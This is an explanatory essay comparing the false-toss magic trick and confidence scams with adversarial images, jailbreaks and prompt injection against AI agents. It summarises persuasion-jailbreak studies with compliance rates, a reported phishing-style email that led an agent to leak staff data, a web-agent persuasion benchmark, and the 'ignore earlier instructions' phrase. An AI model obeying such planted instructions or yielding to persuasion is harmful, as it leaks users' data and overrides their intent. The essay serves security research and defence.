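# Magic Tricks, Small Perturbations and Realistic Attacks on AI Systems

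## What a magic trick and an adversarial example are

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known kind is a photograph changed so slightly that people see no difference, but an image-recognition program mislabels it. Magic tricks are a much older way of causing mistakes on purpose. A magician arranges what an audience sees and expects so that people experience something that did not happen.

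AI systems now do far more than label pictures. Companies sell language models that hold conversations, read their users' email and act on web pages. Attackers often use words against these systems, such as an invented role, a claim of authority, or an instruction placed where the model will read it. On the surface, these attacks look more like people tricking each other than like altered photographs. Researchers disagree about how far the likeness goes. This matters in practice because a developer who thinks of attacks as tiny changes to an input will test a system differently from one who thinks of them as con artistry.

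### The false toss

*Magic and cognition* (De Lucas and Duñabeitia, 2026), a review of the psychological research, defines magic as the effects and techniques that give an observer the experience of an impossible event. Psychologists who study tricks usually distinguish the effect from the method. *A framework for using magic to study the mind* (Rensink and Kuhn, 2015) defines the effect as what the spectator consciously experiences, and the method is whatever the magician does to produce that experience. When a card that a spectator chose turns up in the magician's pocket, the effect is that the card seems to have moved there impossibly, and the method may be that the magician put a card there beforehand. Several methods can usually produce the same effect, and one method can be used for several effects.

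Psychologists call the false toss the Vanishing Ball Illusion. Norman Triplett wrote about it in 1900, and Kuhn and Land studied it in a modern laboratory in *There's more to magic than meets the eye* (2006). A magician twice throws a small ball into the air and catches it, following it up and down with his eyes and head. The third time, he makes the same upward movement with his hand but keeps the ball in his palm. He still looks up along the path the ball would have taken, then acts as if both hands were empty.

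The effect is what spectators typically report, that the ball rose and vanished in mid-air. The method is hiding the ball in the hand and some good acting.

The trick relies on a prior, meaning what an observer expects before the evidence arrives. Here, the observer expects a hand that makes a throwing movement to let go of the ball. Kuhn and Rensink (2016), in *The Vanishing Ball Illusion*, trace this expectation to two sources: long experience of what a throw looks like, and the real throws that the spectator watched seconds earlier. People can report seeing something they only expected because perception relies partly on prediction. Nerve signals take time to travel, and a person who waited for complete information about a moving object would always lag behind it, so the visual system anticipates. The anticipation is usually right, since balls do go up when people throw them, but the magician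 has set up a rare situation in which it is wrong.

The magician's gaze helps to build the illusion. Kuhn, a psychologist and magician, described gaze in the magazine Nautilus as one of the most powerful tools for misdirecting what an audience expects. Rensink and Kuhn define misdirection broadly, as leading the spectator away from the real cause of the effect, so it includes more than looking left to keep people from watching the right hand. *Magic and Misdirection*, a study of where people look during a cups-and-balls routine, highlights a different use of gaze in the false toss. People commonly take the direction of someone's eyes as a sign of where something is, so the magician's upward look adds evidence for a throw that never took place, rather than hiding anything. How much it adds has to be tested by experiment, and *The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick* notes that the illusion holds up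 fairly well without it.

The spectator clearly sees a hand, a face and an upward look, and draws the conclusion they would ordinarily justify. Here, a semantic exploit means an attack or trick that works this way, through the meaning of what the victim perceives: a false context, role, authority or expectation.

### A picture with the wrong label

The classic adversarial example involves a classifier, a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, usually three brightness values for each pixel, so a colour picture 224 pixels on a side is 150,528 numbers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a neural network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly by changing the image so slightly that people could hardly see the difference.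 They called such images "adversarial examples".

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy give the standard example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They started with a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, Google's image-recognition network, labelled correctly. They used the network's internal workings to calculate whether slightly increasing or decreasing each number in the image would push the network further towards error. They then shifted every number in the harmful direction by the smallest difference that an ordinary digital image can record. To a person, both pictures show the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one a gibbon with high confidence.

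Written out, the attacker's problem is short. Let x be the original input, f(x) the label that the classifier gives it, and δ (delta) the change, a row of numbers as long as x itself. The attacker has to find a δ such that

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry i, and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

The inequality means that no number in the image may change by more than ε (epsilon). The other condition requires the label to change. Researchers generally start from an image that the classifier labels correctly, so that any change of label is an error, and they keep x + δ within the range of values that an image can have. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives 8/255 as a typical limit in this research. Digital images commonly store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so under that limit a value of 120 may end anywhere between 112 and 128.

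The mathematics does not guarantee that people cannot see a change of this size. The cap is a proxy, used because "no entry moves by more than ε" is easier to calculate with than "a person would not notice". Other proxies exist. Instead of capping the change, Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong label in advance and looked for the smallest total change that would produce it. They used this method to get a set of unrelated pictures all labelled "ostrich". An attack that aims for a particular wrong answer is called targeted, and one that aims for any wrong answer is called untargeted. Theorists still use the small-change definition, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with a version of it that includes the panda example.

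Goodfellow and colleagues describe changes like δ as small but intentionally worst-case. The attacker searches an enormous number of possible patterns for the one that does the most damage, which may be a great deal because many tiny shifts can add up.

The term "adversarial example" has a narrow and a wide sense. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, use the narrow one, which requires that the input still resemble a valid one to a human. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, drop that condition and count any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. They note that real attackers work under very different constraints. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally and wants to get past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television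 screen, since the viewers are on his side and will put up with it. Someone who hides a command to a voice assistant inside an advertisement needs only a recording that sounds innocent to whoever is in the room. Neither has any reason to keep within ε of an original. The wide sense is the one that carries over to language models. The narrow kind is better called a small perturbation, meaning a change to an input that an attacker has chosen to make a model err, limited in size so that people hardly notice it.

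A magician performing the false toss hides his method from the person he deceives. The panda picture differs because people don't notice the change and still see a panda, while the classifier it fools receives every altered pixel value.

### From image classifiers to language models and agents

For years the field studied programs with narrow jobs. Rando and colleagues list early targets such as spam filters, which attackers tried to slip messages past, and image classifiers, which they tried to make give wrong labels. Success was easy to define and count. Language models changed that, because they write free text on almost any subject and have no single correct label for an attacker to overturn. A failure is now an answer that the developer's rules forbid or an action that the user did not want.

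The cap on the size of the change lost its purpose at the same time, and Rando and colleagues explain why using pictures of cats and dogs. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is right, so a new label counts as an error only if the input stays close to the original. But a language model that should never explain how to build a bomb should refuse the request whatever text surrounds it. The attacker may therefore write anything, at any length, and no obvious ε separates a fair attack from an unfair one.

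Some attackers use this freedom to write semantic exploits, such as role-play scenarios and the persuasion techniques that fraudsters use on people. Others use automated search to find strings of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) that steer the model, whether or not the strings make sense. Of the text attacks, this search is the most similar to the method behind the panda picture, but it typically produces gibberish that any reader would spot at once, whereas the change to the panda picture was invisible.

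A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a language model to produce something it was trained to refuse, such as forbidden instructions written as dialogue for a character in a novel. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user puts instructions in material the model reads, to make it do something the user did not ask for. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a case that newspapers reported, in which researchers planted instructions in their own papers telling any AI reviewer to review them favourably.

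Prompt injection matters most for AI agents, models that read outside material and take actions with tools, such as sending email. When the injected instructions are in a web page, an email or a file, researchers call the injection indirect. An agent that reads them may leak a private document or send a message in its user's name, harming a user who typed nothing unusual. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, an explanatory page for the public, warns against very broad orders, such as telling an agent to go through one's email and do whatever is needed, because they make it easier for hidden text to mislead the agent. It also classes prompt injection as a form of social engineering, meaning attacks that work by manipulating people, and compares it with phishing emails.

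Official terminology has followed the shift from classifiers to agents. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that, according to the summary on the OECD's policy site, has one branch for predictive AI and another for generative AI. The predictive branch includes evasion, the usual term for misleading a trained classifier through its input, along with poisoning and privacy attacks. The generative branch includes direct and indirect prompt injection and the security of agents.

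### What the attacker knows, and how often the attack works

An attack also depends on how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the model's weights, the numbers set during training. For example, a researcher can download an openly published model and calculate an attack from its weights, much as Goodfellow and colleagues did with the panda. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers, like someone using a commercial chatbot. Gilmer and colleagues mention a stricter black-box setting that also limits how many questions the attacker can ask.

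An attack or trick transfers when it works on a victim other than the one it was made for. For example, an image altered to mislead one classifier transfers if it also misleads another that the attacker has never examined. Transfer helps attackers who lack white-box access to their real target, because they can prepare the attack on a model of their own. Similarly, a trick that a magician has worked out on adults in one country may or may not transfer to children, or to audiences elsewhere.

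The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal. If 12 out of 100 planted emails lead an agent to forward a private file, the rate is 12%. Successes are fairly easy to count for agents, because the file was either forwarded or not. For jailbreaks, someone has to decide whether an answer was harmful, and researchers often use another language model to do this. Rando and colleagues complain that many of these automatic judges score any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. They also note that companies update their models without announcing it, so a published rate applies to one version of a system and may not hold a few months later.

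### Magic shows and confidence tricks

"Deception" covers both stage acts and fraud, which differ in ways that matter for AI. A confidence trick is a fraud that wins the victim's trust with a false story. For example, a caller claims to work for a bank's fraud department and persuades a customer to move her savings into a "safe" account.

A magic audience knows it is being deceived, whereas the customer does not. In *Playing magic tricks to deep neural networks untangles human deception* (2019), Zaghi-Lara, Gea and colleagues suggest an analogy between magic tricks and adversarial images, and describe the good spectator as someone who voluntarily enters into the experience of the impossible. Viewers know about the deception in the laboratory, too. Kuhn and Rensink told their participants beforehand that they would see a magic trick and asked them to work out how it was done.

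A magic trick has to end with something the audience recognises as impossible, and at that moment they know that something was hidden from them, whereas a fraud works best when nothing ever seems odd. A spectator at the false toss only has to watch, but a fraudster needs the victim to act, usually by handing over money or information.

The mechanism can still be much the same. A scam caller relies on the customer's belief that banks phone people about suspicious payments, just as a magician relies on the audience's belief that a throwing hand releases the ball. Both are semantic exploits, which use a person's reasonable expectations to deceive them.

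An AI agent that reads a planted email is closer to the bank customer than to the audience of a magic trick, because it has not agreed to a performance and the attacker wants it to act. But its developers may have prepared it for such attacks. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones and to ignore injected ones. An agent trained this way resembles a customer who has read the bank's leaflet about fraud but does not know which of today's calls is fraudulent.

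Do attacks on capable AI systems deceive the way a magician does, through meaning and expectation, or the way the altered panda image does, through changes that mean nothing to a human observer? And where the comparison with magic does fit, in what ways is it still inaccurate?

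## The view that realistic attacks on AI resemble tricks and confidence games

On this view, real attacks on capable AI systems resemble the false toss more than the panda picture. These systems respond to the meaning of what they read, so the easiest way to mislead one is to give it a false story that fits its expectations. The argument starts from a theory of why tricks work on people, and much of the evidence comes from researchers who have tried the techniques of salesmen and fraudsters on language models.

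### How a trick uses what the spectator expects

The neuroscientists Pablo Grassi and Andreas Bartels, of the University of Tübingen, have proposed a Bayesian account of magic. In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with a prior belief and adjusts it according to how well each possible explanation predicts what they observe. Grassi and Bartels treat the "wow" of a magic trick as a jump in surprise, which comes from the gap between what the spectator predicted and what the spectator saw. They define misdirection as everything a magician does to make that gap as large as possible, whether by planting new beliefs, using beliefs the spectator already holds, or controlling what the spectator attends to.

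The false toss can be worked through in numbers, all of them invented here for illustration. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (chance of the evidence if he threw the ball ÷ chance of the evidence if he kept it)

A spectator has watched a magician throw a ball twice. When his hand goes up a third time, she puts the odds that he threw the ball at 99 to 1. She then sees no ball in the air. This is only weak evidence against a throw, because a small ball moves fast and she may have been looking at the magician's face. If seeing no ball is 0.3 times as likely when he threw it as when he kept it, her new odds are 99 × 0.3 = 29.7, or about 30 to 1. She is still about 97% sure that he threw the ball, even though its absence was the best clue to the method.

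Then no ball comes down, and the magician's hands look empty. If he threw the ball, she would give this outcome perhaps 1 chance in 1,000, since balls come down. If he kept it, she would expect to see it in his hand, so she might give empty-looking hands 1 chance in 20. Weighted by how likely she thought each explanation was, this outcome had about 1 chance in 400. It was unlikely under both explanations, which is a fair description of seeing something that seems impossible. A viewer who knows that magicians can hide a ball in the palm would find the same sight unremarkable.

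Plikat, Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical surprise signals in naturalistic violation of expectations*, used a brain scanner to study how knowing the way a trick works affects viewers. Volunteers watched short films of a professional magician making balls, playing cards and pencils appear, vanish or change colour. The researchers then explained the tricks, showed the same films again and analysed data from 24 viewers. Frontal and parietal areas of the brain responded to every kind of trick, and the response rose with the surprise that viewers reported. After the explanations, activity in sensory areas carried less information about which kind of trick a viewer was watching, which the researchers interpreted as a drop in surprise signals. The result fits the Bayesian account, but most theories would also predict that an explained trick surprises people less. Because viewers cannot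 unlearn a method, the explained showings always came later, when the films were more familiar.

### The same sum for a forged request

Suppose an assistant, human or machine, handles email for a busy office and gets a message asking it to send a staff record to an outside address. Most such requests in this office are genuine, so the assistant starts with odds of 19 to 1 that this one is too (the numbers are again invented). One detail is odd, such as an address the office has never used, and the assistant thinks that detail is ten times as likely in a forged request as in a genuine one. The odds fall to 1.9 to 1, low enough that a careful clerk would phone to check the request.

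The message also carries signs of authority, such as the right job titles and a mention of the compliance department. The assistant believes that genuine requests carry such signs five times as often as forged ones, so the odds rise again, to 9.5 to 1. It is now about 90% confident that the request is genuine, so it sends the record.

The fraud depends on the factor of five. That factor may be accurate for ordinary mail, but a competent forger includes the signs of authority every time, so they don't help distinguish his mail from genuine mail, and the odds should have stayed at 1.9. The magician's upward look in the false toss is the same kind of counterfeit evidence.

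Magicians and fraudsters both manipulate the victim's prior beliefs and how much weight the victim gives each piece of evidence. But a magician wants the trick to end in surprise, while a fraudster wants to avoid surprise altogether. When a forged message has to contain something odd, the fraudster compensates by adding more signs that all is well.

### OpenAI's argument from attacks on its agents

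OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), by Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu, makes the most direct claim that real attackers work like this. Shadwell and Spânu write that early prompt injections could be as simple as a direct order to AI agents placed in a Wikipedia article, which models that had never met hostile text in training would often obey. Smarter models fell for this less often, so attackers added elements of social engineering. In OpenAI's experience, the most effective real attacks now increasingly resemble social engineering more than plain commands to override earlier instructions.

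Their example is an email that outside security researchers reported to the company in 2025. Each part of the email makes the next seem normal. It opens with a pleasantry and mentions documents that the recipient supposedly asked about in a meeting the previous Thursday, which implies that sender and recipient already know each other. Its subject is a company restructuring, where one would expect to find employees' personal details. It then lists tasks, placing the handling of an employee's name and address among ordinary office work such as finishing job descriptions and checking budgets with the finance department. Further down, it tells any AI assistant reading it that the assistant has full authorisation, and it describes the attacker's destination as a compliance system that needs the data for validation.

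In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time. The wording of the tester's request to ChatGPT contributed to this. It asked for thorough research on the day's emails and told the model to check every source that might have information about a new-employee process, so an email about employee records fit what the agent had been asked to find.

A success rate of 50% is high for an attack that leaks private data, but OpenAI reports it for only one email and one user request, without the number of trials. OpenAI also gives no result for a plainer email with the same instructions and no office story, so it is unclear how much the story contributed to the attack's success. The email is a confidence trick, but its passage about the assistant's authorisation was written specially for the software. That passage would look strange to a human reader, who would probably wonder why a colleague was writing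 to the software.

Many companies recommend AI firewalls, programs that sit between an agent and the outside world and try to separate malicious inputs from ordinary ones. According to OpenAI, these usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context that would expose it. A filter that looks for strange strings would find none in an email about budgets.

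Shadwell and Spânu compare the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The worker acts for an employer but spends the day listening to outsiders, some of whom falsely claim that a refund never arrived or make threats to get one. A sensible employer assumes that some of these people will succeed. It trains its staff, but it also caps refunds per customer and runs systems that flag suspicious messages, to limit the harm one deceived worker can do.

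OpenAI applies the same thinking to ChatGPT. An attacker needs a way to influence the system and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. For the rest, a mechanism named Safe Url is meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission.

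This is good advice whether or not the analogy holds. Limiting what a deceived agent can send would help just as much if the attacker had used a string of gibberish, so the success of such limits wouldn't show that attacks are a form of social engineering. OpenAI bases its claim about what the most effective attacks look like on its own experience and publishes no counts with it. The way to check the claim is to look at attacks that people have found in the wild.

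### What protects people from con artists

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan approach the same comparison from the human side. They imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the worker to ignore earlier instructions and hand over the money in the till. They ask why no worker would do it.

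They answer that people have several layers of defence. Instinct makes people careful about anything with a large or irreversible downside. Repeated dealings with others teach them whom to trust. Employers add procedures, such as rules on when to ask a manager. People also have what they call an interruption reflex, which makes them stop and think again when something feels off. The clerk in the forged-request example shows this reflex by reaching for the phone at odds of 1.9 to 1.

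Successful con artists have to get past all this, which is why their schemes are often slow. Schneier and Raghavan mention the Depression-era "big store" frauds, in which teams of swindlers set up entire fake businesses to draw people in, and modern online scams in which the fraudster builds trust over many exchanges. Some schemes need only a telephone, as in the 1990s and 2000s, when a caller claiming to be a police officer persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees.

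Language models, they argue, lack most of these protections. A worker in doubt might say he has to ask his boss, but a model will simply decide, because its developers built it to give answers and please its users. It also has no interruption reflex. They add that models process trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel, a weakness with no close human counterpart. As a result, they say, models are far more gullible than people and regularly fall for flattery, appeals to what everyone else is doing, and false urgency.

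### Experiments with human persuasion techniques

These are things that psychologists have studied in people for decades, so researchers can test them on models with some care.

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, made an early large attempt to jailbreak models through persuasion. They sorted existing jailbreaks by how human the attacker takes the model to be. Appending an optimised string of gibberish treats the model as an algorithm, and setting up a role-play treats it as a follower of instructions. They proposed treating it as a human-like communicator that can be persuaded. They compiled 40 persuasion techniques from the social-science literature, ranging from evidence and expert endorsement to false promises and threats, and trained a model to rewrite a plain harmful request using any of them. GPT-4 graded the answers to the rewritten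 requests from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak.

"How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them" reports that persuasive prompts succeeded more than 92% of the time within ten trials against Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, better than the automated attacks it used for comparison. Allowing ten trials raises the success rate considerably. If one attempt works a quarter of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is about 94%. All three models are several generations old, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

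*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) used a tighter design, in which each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone. The prompts asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. The persuasive versions used seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper. People tend to defer to experts (authority), act consistently with what they have already done (commitment), help those who praise them (liking), return favours (reciprocity), hurry when time is short (scarcity), do what others do (social proof) and favour their own group (unity). For authority, the persuasive prompt claimed that a world-famous AI developer had said the model would help, and the control attributed the same claim to a man who knew nothing about AI.

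Across 28,000 conversations, compliance averaged 33.3% with the control prompts and 72.0% with the persuasive ones. The gain was smaller, about 28 percentage points, in a larger set of 70,000 conversations that tested three more insults and two more drugs. In a pilot with GPT-4o, a larger model, persuasion raised compliance in only about half the cases. In the rest, the model already complied nearly always or nearly never.

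Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated their earlier work on newer systems in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which come from three different companies and reason before they answer. They asked for help making six regulated substances and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, 126,000 in all. Compliance, full or partial, rose from 35.3% to 51.3% when the prompt used a persuasion principle. It rose for all 21 pairings of model and principle, and 19 of those gains were statistically significant.

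The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the models complied, first with the control prompt and then with the persuasive one, rounded to whole numbers.

| Principle | Insult (2025) | Lidocaine (2025) | Six regulated substances (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32 → 72 | 5 → 95 | 25 → 35 |
| Commitment | 19 → 100 | 1 → 100 | 47 → 83 |
| Liking | 28 → 50 | 100 → 100 | 19 → 26 |
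| Reciprocity | 12 → 23 | 85 → 92 | 24 → 31 |
| Scarcity | 13 → 85 | 48 → 77 | 54 → 63 |
| Social proof | 90 → 96 | 1 → 18 | 57 → 76 |
| Unity | 2 → 47 | 30 → 54 | 23 → 45 |

The 2026 result is the best evidence for the persuasion half of this view. The controls are close matches, and the effect appears in models from three developers. But the researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so the 16-point gain is little evidence of how persuasion affects requests that models almost always refuse.

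GPT-4o mini explained how to make lidocaine in under 1% of conversations with one control prompt and in almost 100% with another, though neither prompt used a persuasion principle. The supposedly neutral wording around the request mattered as much as any principle did. A human chemist might be open to flattery, but it is hard to imagine one whose answer changed that much because of incidental phrasing.

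Commitment had the largest effect in both studies, but it may work on language models for a different reason than it works on people. The researchers first got the model to grant a milder request, such as a softer insult, and then made the real one. A person who has agreed once may agree again to seem consistent. A language model predicts how a text continues, and if the assistant in a conversation has just complied, it will probably comply again. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

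Newer models seem harder to persuade. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, a summary from the researchers' business school, describes the 2026 effects as markedly weaker than those in the earlier study. The two studies used different requests, so the drop from roughly 40 points to 16 cannot be attributed entirely to better models. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes named the tactic, and one remarked that the user was "trying to butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told the psychology news site PsyPost that compliance plummets when a model detects a persuasion tactic (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*). To create time pressure that worked, they had to bury a countdown to a reboot in a long list of dull technical details. They also found that models were more likely to comply when told that a survey of people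 favoured compliance, whereas a survey of AIs had no effect.

### Where the likeness to people breaks down

If models had simply absorbed human responses to persuasion, other well-known techniques should work on them too. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested the door-in-the-face technique on nine models. The technique is to ask for far too much, get a refusal, and then ask for what one wanted all along. In the original 1975 field experiment on people, it raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%, and later reviews found a small but reliable effect.

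Jordan's target requests were mild. Each asked for a negative opinion about a class of institution, such as which member deserved a particular criticism. Jordan first demanded a complete ranking, declared objectively correct, with an insult for anyone who disagreed. After refusing that, Anthropic's Opus 5 answered the smaller request 65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when Jordan made that request directly. Three other Anthropic models also became more compliant. Compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 58.8% to 43.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

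Jordan tested all three models from the 2026 persuasion study. All three had yielded to Cialdini's principles, but this technique did not make any of them significantly more compliant, and Haiku 4.5's compliance fell by 16 points. Jordan also tried riskier requests that the models had refused in public safety tests, many of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant with these requests, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points.

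One of Jordan's controls favours the view that meaning matters. All nine models were more compliant after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing something unrelated. The models were responding to how the two requests were related, which an account based on surface oddities of the text would not obviously predict. How they responded to that relation depended on who had trained them.

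### Persuasion aimed at agents

In all of those experiments the persuader was the user. An attacker can also plant persuasion in the pages that an agent reads. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested this on working copies of six popular sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They gave agents 18 everyday tasks, such as checking a calendar. They placed a message in text that an ordinary user could edit, urging the agent to click a button or link to an outside website. Each message combined one of Cialdini's principles with one of five known methods for manipulating models. One calendar entry, for instance, was made to look like an administrator's notice about a legally required step. A click counted as success because the attacker then controls what the agent reads next.

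The agents clicked in about 25% of 3,780 runs. Of the six models, GPT-5 clicked least often, at 13%, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, at 43%. Meta's LLaMA 4 Maverick clicked in 17% of its runs, but it completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, so its low rate may reflect inability more than caution. These were the leading models of 2025, and current ones may do better.

The finding that best fits the confidence-trick view concerns what Korgul and colleagues call tailoring, or matching the planted message to the agent's task. When the message referred to that task, for example by offering details of the event the user had asked about, the success rate rose, in one case nearly sixfold. A good fraudster similarly finds out what the victim expects to hear that day. In terms of the worked example, tailoring raises the starting odds that a message is legitimate, before the agent weighs anything else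 in it.

The results for the persuasion principles support this view less strongly. Social proof accounted for 18.1% of successful attacks and unity for 10.4%. The seven principles appeared equally often, so an even split would give each about 14%, and the spread is modest. Every message in the main benchmark used some principle, so the benchmark cannot show how much persuasion adds to a bare instruction. Links presented as buttons worked more than three times as often as hyperlinks, and it is not clear that this difference has anything to do with trust.

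Persuasion can also bias models when nobody is asking for anything forbidden. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that seven techniques, including flattery, pity and appeals to authority, can systematically bias the marks that language models give to written answers.

### Would these attacks fool a child?

Schneier and Raghavan describe the flattery and false urgency that work on models as tricks that "wouldn't fool a third-grader". This could count against the comparison with confidence tricks, which fool competent adults with a plausible story. If a model fails on a trick that a child would see through, the reason may have little to do with plausibility, and calling the attack a "con" or the model "gullible" would hide that.

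A fraud on a naive victim is still a confidence trick, because the victim acts on a false belief about who is asking and why. Adults also do absurd things when a caller cuts them off from their usual checks, as the fast-food managers did. An AI agent is always somewhat in that position, since it often has no colleague to ask and no memory of earlier scams. Crude tricks also seem to be working less well. OpenAI reports that smarter models are less vulnerable to plain commands, and Meincke and Shapiro had to disguise their time pressure before it worked on newer models. If that continues, the attacks that still succeed should be ones that would also give an adult some trouble.

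This reply answers the point about children better than the oddities in the data. Naivety does not explain the swing from under 1% to almost 100% on control wording, or why models from different companies respond to a rejected demand in opposite ways.

Another objection is that Grassi and Bartels wrote about people, and these experiments don't show that a language model weighs the odds that a request is genuine. A defender can reply that the Bayesian account describes only how victims behave, not the process that produces the behaviour. Spectators at the false toss don't multiply 99 by 0.3 either. On this reading, the account needs only to predict the direction in which behaviour changes, and in several respects it does. Tailored messages work better than generic ones, an expert's endorsement works better than an unknown person's, and a tactic that the model has spotted tends to fail.

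The account is easy to fit afterwards, because freely chosen priors can explain almost any result. Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why persuasion works on models, but they consider a simpler explanation the most plausible. They suggest that models were trained on a vast amount of text in which people defer to credentials and return favours, and that human raters then rewarded the models for being polite and cooperative. If so, a letterhead could make a model comply without the model judging whether the letter is real.

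An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could ask a model how likely it is that a message is genuine, then check whether its actions follow its answer and whether signs of authority still affect it once it has concluded that the message is forged. If the model were weighing odds, a letterhead it believed to be fake should have no effect. The persuasion experiments recorded only whether models complied. The closest evidence is Meincke and Shapiro's remark in an interview that compliance plummets once a model detects the tactic. This suggests that suspicion has some effect, but they gave no figures.

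## The view that small perturbations reveal the more basic weakness

A change of incidental wording moved the rate at which GPT-4o mini explained how to make lidocaine from under 1% to almost 100%. A theory of stories and trust does not explain this well, but it is less surprising if we start from the altered panda picture. On this view, trained models respond to features of their input that people ignore, and an attacker who finds those features does not need a story. Small perturbations show this weakness in isolation, because the altered picture contains no false claim that a person could believe or doubt. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that even when a model outperforms people on ordinary data, an attacker can often reduce its accuracy to that of random guessing.

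Supporters of this view use arithmetic to explain why tiny changes add up. They also make the practical argument that researchers can measure such attacks exactly.

### Why tiny changes add up

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues explained the panda by starting with a very simple classifier. It multiplies each number in the picture by a fixed weight, adds up the results and chooses a label according to the total, or score. For a picture x and weights w, the score is

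w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

An attacker who adds a change δ to the picture shifts the score by w·δ, the sum of all the terms wᵢδᵢ. No δᵢ may exceed ε in either direction. Each term is therefore largest when the attacker moves that number by the full ε, up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative. The term then equals ε|wᵢ|. The attacker can choose every δᵢ separately, so the largest possible shift is

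ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A colour picture 224 pixels on a side consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1, that every weight is 0.01 in size (an invented figure), and that ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. Each number can shift the score by only about 0.0003, but together they can shift it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255, which is about 47. If the classifier labels a picture "panda" when its score is above 0, and the original picture scores 30, the altered picture scores about −17 and is no longer labelled "panda".

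Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each number goes up or down by the full ε. About half of the changes raise the score and the rest lower it, so they nearly cancel out. The remainder typically grows with the square root of the number of terms, so it is about 0.01 × 8/255 × √150,528, or 0.12. The picture that scored 30 still scores about 30. The attacker changes each number by the same amount as the noise does, but the effect is almost 400 times larger because every change moves the score in the same direction.

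The possible shift in the score also grows in proportion to how many numbers the picture contains, because the cap on each number stays the same. With the same weights, the score for a grey picture 28 pixels on a side, which has 784 numbers, could shift by only about 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to accidental steganography, the hiding of a message inside innocent-looking data. A linear score responds to any signal that lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the picture are far stronger.

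### What the sum explains about deep networks

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many deep networks behave much like a weighted sum, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. They therefore treated each network as linear around a given picture and calculated the most damaging change in one step. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they allowed each pixel's brightness to change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits readable. A simple linear classifier then mislabelled 99.9% of the altered digits. A neural network mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. If strong curvature in the network caused the errors, a method that ignores curvature should have produced far fewer of them.

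The linear account also explains why adding random noise to the training data failed as a defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits this way, and the networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked digits, depending on the type of noise. Training on the worst-case changes instead, known as adversarial training, cut the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when the retrained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

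*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation. Many neural networks are made of flat pieces joined at creases, like a folded sheet of paper, and are exactly linear within each piece. The linear explanation predicts that a picture and its altered version lie on the same piece. The researchers found that the two lie on different pieces, and that there are more creases in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. They concluded that this falsifies the linear explanation.

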